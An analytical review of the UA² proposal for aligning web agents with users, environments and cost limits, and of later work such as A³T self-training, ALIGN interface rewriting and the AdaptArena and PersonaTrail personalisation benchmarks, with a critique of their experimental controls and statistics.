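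Correcting these errors would not make the expensive methods worth their price. At the table's prices, 500 tasks would cost about $7 with the new agent and $2,754 with LATS. Other tests also support the complaint about cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) ran agents five times each on 164 programming problems. With GPT-4, LATS solved 88.0% for $134.50, Reflexion solved 87.8% for $3.90, and a simple baseline solved 93.2% for $2.45. The pattern has held with newer models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive run was among the best available for its price on only one of nine benchmarks.

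### What the tests support

The experiment is decent evidence that researchers should report what their agents cost to run, and that a cheap memory can compete with an expensive search in this shop. It also suggests that hidden preferences and reordered results each make the tasks harder. Part of the effect of hidden preferences comes from the scoring, since any agent that ignores them must lose points once they count toward the score.

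Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 agents in the original shop on 50 instructions. ReAct had a reward of 53.8 and a success rate of 28.0%, and LATS had 75.9 and 38.0%. In the modified shop, ReAct's reward is only 3.5 points lower, but its success rate is 20 points lower. Hidden preferences could produce this pattern, because missing one requirement out of four lowers the reward by 25 points but makes the whole attempt a failure. But the tasks and models also differ, so the drop can't be attributed to the new features.

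The evidence for *unified* alignment is much weaker. The new agent shows a possible gain on human intentions, no gain on environmental dynamics and no saving over ReAct. One could describe this result without the three principles, as ReAct doing slightly better when it has a memory of past purchases.

Testing the principles would require comparing the new agent with agents that aim only at human intentions, and the experiment includes none. Agents that question their users are missing because involving people takes effort. But the authors' list of methods for human intentions also includes ExpeL, which learns from past experience, and MemGPT, which manages a long-term memory. Neither needs a person on hand to answer questions. If one of these performed as well as the new agent, remembering the user would explain the benefit without a theory about combining three aims. An even simpler control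 would be to paste the user's last ten instructions into ReAct's prompt.

The preprint also reports no version of the agent with a part removed. The authors could have given all ten users a shared memory, stored runs without filtering them by reward, or retrieved a random old plan instead of the closest one. If a random plan worked just as well, the benefit would come from having any example in the prompt. Results by task number would also help, because an agent that learns about its user should increase its lead over ReAct from the first task to the fiftieth.

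Running ReAct on all 500 tasks in the missing fourth version of the shop, with neither added feature, would have cost about $6.50. If the effects of the two features add up, ReAct should score about 56.2 + 57.8 − 50.3 = 63.7 there. A clearly lower score would have supported the case for simultaneous alignment.

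## Reception and later work on the three requirements

UA² seems to have had little influence outside the group that proposed it. The proceedings page for the ICML version, *Position: Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment* (2024), has no reviews. Three web searches and four arXiv searches in December 2026 found no published critique or replication, and no other group that used the modified WebShop. So few searches may well have missed some citing papers.

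The only confirmed citation of the UA² paper is in *ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes a training method called A³T. Three of its six authors also wrote the UA² paper. It cites UA² once, for the point that building many agent frameworks takes a lot of human effort and many calls to commercial models, and does not use the three principles.

Other researchers have since taken up the problem behind the first principle, alignment with people, apparently independently of UA². *AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark for personalised shopping on the open web, says that no existing benchmark explicitly evaluates personalisation, although UA² had added user profiles to WebShop two years earlier. Two other 2026 benchmarks, AdaptArena and PersonaTrail, test whether agents can infer unstated preferences, and neither cites UA².

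### Training an agent on its own runs

The UA² agent added a memory to an unchanged language model, whereas A³T, from March 2024, trains the model itself. Training a ReAct-style agent requires examples with a written reason before each action. People or expensive models usually have to supply these examples, but A³T generates them automatically.

1. The agent retries a training task that it failed. At each step it has a 50% chance of trying a random action instead of its own choice.
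2. When it takes a random action, a second prompt, called ActRe, makes up a reason for it afterwards.
3. The program puts that reason in front of the action, so the run reads as if the agent had thought first.
4. The environment scores the result. The program keeps these new runs only if they succeed, and pairs them with the agent's original failure.
5. Training makes the successful runs more likely and the failure less likely. The improved agent then collects more runs.

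The update to the model follows the gradient

(1/M) Σ R(τ) ∇ log p(τ)

where the sum runs over M recorded runs τ, R(τ) is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and p(τ) is the probability that the model gives to the text of the run. For one failure f and K successes s on the same task, the sum can be rewritten as

(1 − 1/K) Σ ∇ log p(s) + (1/K) Σ [∇ log p(s) − ∇ log p(f)]

The first term trains the agent to imitate successes, and the second trains it to separate successes from failures. With only one success, the first term vanishes and training becomes unstable, so A³T collects several successes for each failure.

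The text of a run includes the environment's responses, so the model also learns to predict what the shop will show next. The usual version of this training method leaves those responses out. Including them gives the agent something like the world model that UA² recommends, but how much this helps is unclear because the paper's ablations vary the rewards and the choice of runs, not whether the responses are included.

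In the original WebShop, a small open model (Mistral 7B) trained this way succeeded on 49.0% of 500 test tasks with a reward of 73.9, compared with 50.0% and 75.5 for average human shoppers. The paper also gives a success rate of 54.8%, but this counts a task as solved if any of four successive agents solved it. This is possible in a simulator, which can score four purchases and keep the best, but a real customer would have to return the other three.

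Training with a negative score for failures gave 49.0%, compared with 45.6% for training on successes alone in the same round. The negative score may have helped, but each rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

The UA² tests lack a control in which ReAct runs in a shop with neither added feature. If the effects of the two features simply add, ReAct's reward there would be about 63.7. As a rough substitute for this control, the A³T paper reports that ReAct with GPT-3.5 scored 68.5 in the original WebShop. This score gives no sign that the two features are especially hard in combination, but the tasks are different and the version of GPT-3.5 may be too.

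Training also complicates the idea of self-constraints. The trained agent makes one cheap attempt at each task, and UA² would record its cost as zero because it counts only calls to commercial models. The expense comes earlier, from the training itself and up to 20 new runs for each failed training task. This is wasteful if the agent buys one pair of shoes but worthwhile if it buys a million. UA² doesn't specify the period over which an agent should economise.

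### Rewriting the environment's messages

*Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second requirement. Three of its five authors had worked on UA², but it cites A³T and not the UA² paper.

Their main example comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. If an agent tries to examine a cabinet without walking to it first, the simulation responds "Nothing happens," and the agent may conclude that the cabinet is empty. When Liu and colleagues replaced this one message with an explanation that the agent must go to the cabinet first, the success rate of a simple agent rose from 13.4% to 31.3%.

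ALIGN is a system for reducing agent-environment misalignment, which its paper defines as the difference between the state an agent expects after its action and the state that follows, caused by an interface that gives the agent too little information. ALIGN writes a better interface in Python, with two modules. InferRules gives the agent the environment's unstated rules before the task starts, and WrapStep adds an explanation to the environment's response after each action. The underlying simulation stays the same.

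To write this code, one language model reads failed runs and proposes possible misunderstandings, and another writes an interface to fix them. Both test their proposals in the environment before the system accepts them. Without these tests, the success rate in ALFWorld rose from 13% to between 22% and 24% after one round, then fell to almost zero.

Averaged over five kinds of agent using a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), the generated interfaces had the following effects.

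| Benchmark | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 45.67 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 10.07 |
| WebShop | 6.59 |
| M³ToolEval (use of software tools) | 6.39 |

Stronger models also improved. The success rate of GPT-4.1 agents in ALFWorld rose from 73.88% to 93.28%, or from 99 to 125 of the 134 test tasks. WrapStep accounted for most of the improvement in ALFWorld. Removing it lowered the small model's success rate by an average of 31.8 points, compared with 6.7 points for removing InferRules.

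This is much better evidence than the UA² experiment provided that agents fail because they misunderstand their environment. Low ALFWorld scores that looked like poor reasoning by the agent were largely caused by a bad error message from the environment.

However, ALIGN covers only part of what UA² calls environmental dynamics. In ALIGN's formal model, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, so nothing happens by chance and the rules never change. The agent's only difficulty is that it can't observe enough. Even with the rules explained, a traveller's agent can't predict whether the payment server will fail this time. Someone also has to discover the rules before the wrapper can provide them, which is easier in a simulator that can be restarted than on a railway's booking site.

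The gain may be smaller in WebShop because its pages were clearer to begin with. Liu and colleagues used the original shop, where clicks don't affect the search results. In the modified shop, InferRules could be used to tell the agent that its clicks will reorder the results. This would be a simple test of whether the environment gap arises because the agent doesn't know that rule.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

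In the modified WebShop, every instruction came with a sentence about the user's lasting preference. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) provides no such sentence, so agents have to work out preferences from recordings of the user's earlier activity on three simulated sites: a shop, a discussion forum and a map.

The benchmark has ten invented users with twelve preferences each, such as travelling by bicycle or sorting products by name. To make the recordings, Shin and colleagues told an AI agent each preference and had it do a suitable task. They then removed the preferences from the instructions for the test tasks. For example, a user asks how long it takes to get "from here" to a park, and the answer depends on the user walking everywhere and living in Lawrence County, Indiana. Half of the 480 test tasks depend on one preference and half on two, and none give partial credit.

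The paper's own agent, AdaptiveAgent, searches the user's history for the two recordings whose screenshots best match the new instruction. A small model, GPT-5-nano, describes the user's preference based on these recordings, and the agent receives this description along with the task. The table shows success rates for two of the six models tested.

| Information about the user | Gemini-3-Pro (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
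|---|---|---|
| None | 7.71 | 7.92 |
| Recordings of a user with opposing preferences | 7.50 | 7.71 |
| Recordings of the right user (AdaptiveAgent) | 15.62 | 11.67 |
| Profile that GPT-5 wrote from all the user's recordings | 17.71 | 14.17 |
| Correct profile with all twelve preferences | 68.33 | 41.87 |
| Only the preferences needed for the task | 82.92 | 62.92 |

The second row is the kind of control the UA² experiment needed. The gain disappears when the examples come from the wrong person, so the agent must be learning something about its user. It isn't learning much, though, since for Gemini-3-Pro the recordings close only about a tenth of the gap between knowing nothing and knowing the relevant preferences.

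Most failures happen after the search. In 72% of tasks, one of the two retrieved recordings is the right one, but Gemini-3-Pro acts on the right preference in only 28%. Agents often confuse filtering products with sorting them because the pages look alike. Even when Gemini-3-Pro acts on the right preference, it completes the task less than half the time, because it gets stuck in loops, fails to stop or can't get a button to work.

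The low scores are weaker evidence about the six models than they seem, because every model depends on the same search method and the same description from GPT-5-nano. A stronger model in place of GPT-5-nano might extract more, but GPT-5 recovered only 52% of the preferences when it summarised each user's recordings, while two human annotators who watched 60 of the recordings identified 86%. More capable models have also come out since these tests.

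One of the paper's diagnoses looks wrong. For the preference between saving products to a wishlist and putting them in the cart, the search finds the right recording only 5% of the time, but agents act on the right preference 63% of the time. Shin and colleagues treat the 63% as the rate once the agent has the right recording. This category has 20 single-preference tasks, so 5% is one task, and three models' results on one task can't average 63%. The figure must cover all 20 tasks, and an agent that guessed between the two options would get about half of them right.

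They also describe combining two preferences as a major bottleneck, because Gemini-3-Pro's success rate falls from 22.9% with one preference to 8.3% with two. If the agent satisfied each preference independently 22.9% of the time, it would satisfy both in 0.229² = 5.2% of tasks. The actual rate is a little higher, and the same is true for GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Qwen-3-VL. This comparison is crude, since some failures have nothing to do with preferences, but the drop can be explained without any special difficulty in combining them. A similar check would be needed before concluding that UA²'s three requirements are harder to meet together than separately.

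The last two rows of the table concern knowing when a preference does not apply, a problem the UA² tests barely covered. Gemini-3-Pro scores almost 15 points lower when it gets all twelve preferences instead of only the relevant ones. In one example, an agent looking for blue cheese correctly remembered that the user likes European cheese, but it also applied an unrelated sorting preference and returned the wrong product.

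### What a memory should contain

AdaptArena gives its agents short recordings that each demonstrate one preference. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) uses longer browsing histories from 317 real websites. The users in both are invented. Queries in the *PERSONATRAIL* benchmark either rely on a habit, such as a favourite genre of book, or refer to a particular past visit.

Its histories are also harder to exploit by simple counting. A script that picks the most frequent interaction in the whole history finds the right preference for only 7% of single-site queries, because the most common clicks are on items such as menus and cookie banners. When the script is given the relevant sessions and the type of preference, it reaches 86%. The instructions in UA²'s shop came close to giving the agent both pieces of information.

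PersonaTrail also has evidence about what an agent should remember. The UA² agent stored the key actions from successful purchases. AWM similarly turns past runs into reusable procedures, but the procedures tend to lose details that reveal preferences. PersonaTrail's method, PACMem, keeps a factual record of each visit and a separate description of recurring habits. With Claude Haiku 4.5, AWM succeeded on 32% of single-site preference queries and PACMem on 63%. UA²'s memory may preserve preferences better than AWM's, because a stored search for "cruelty free toner" still contains the preference.

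The benchmark also tests simply giving the agent the raw history. With Gemini-3-Flash, the agent succeeded on 30% of preference queries this way, compared with 45% when it had both of PACMem's memories. So organising the history helps, at least when it is long and full of irrelevant clicks. A UA² agent had a much easier task, with ten short instructions that it could look up.

### Asking the user to adapt

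All of this work treats the user's habits as fixed and has the agent adapt to them. In *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should define alignment explicitly and account for how people and AI systems adapt to each other over time. They extend "alignment" to the person giving the instructions, whereas UA² extends it to the environment and the agent's budget.

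AdaptArena's results show how much that other direction could matter. If the user adds "I'm walking, and I live in Lawrence County", the agent has roughly the information it gets in the last row of the table, where it succeeds 83% of the time rather than 16%. For now, an extra sentence like this from the user helps the agent far more than searching through old recordings.

Users may not know which of their habits the agent needs to hear about, and having to spell everything out defeats part of the purpose of an assistant. Having the agent ask a clarifying question would be a reasonable compromise. PersonaTrail leaves clarifying questions to future work, as the UA² paper did, so these benchmarks still provide no way to compare the drawbacks of asking with those of guessing.

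### Keeping tests stable and counting costs

Real websites create a conflict between UA²'s second principle and reproducible testing. If a shop changes its pages, an agent should cope, but researchers can no longer compare this month's score with last month's. PersonaTrail replays old runs before each round of evaluation. If too few of them still work, a language model checks whether the task is possible some other way, and the maintainers repair or remove the tasks that fail both checks. This is sensible maintenance, but it removes some of the change that agents should face under UA². AdaptArena avoids the problem by using controlled copies of websites.

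Both benchmarks limit agents to 30 steps, which, like UA²'s cap of 15, is a weak self-constraint. Neither includes monetary cost in its score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* publishes costs next to accuracy, which meets UA²'s reporting requirement, but reporting costs after a run doesn't test whether an agent can plan within a budget.

The omission matters especially for the memory methods. PACMem uses language-model calls to divide up the browsing history, summarise each episode, describe habits and choose which memories to retrieve. An agent with the raw history skips that preparation but has to process much more text during the task. Which approach uses less computation overall depends on how often the user comes back, and PersonaTrail reports success rates in its main results but not the computation used by either approach.
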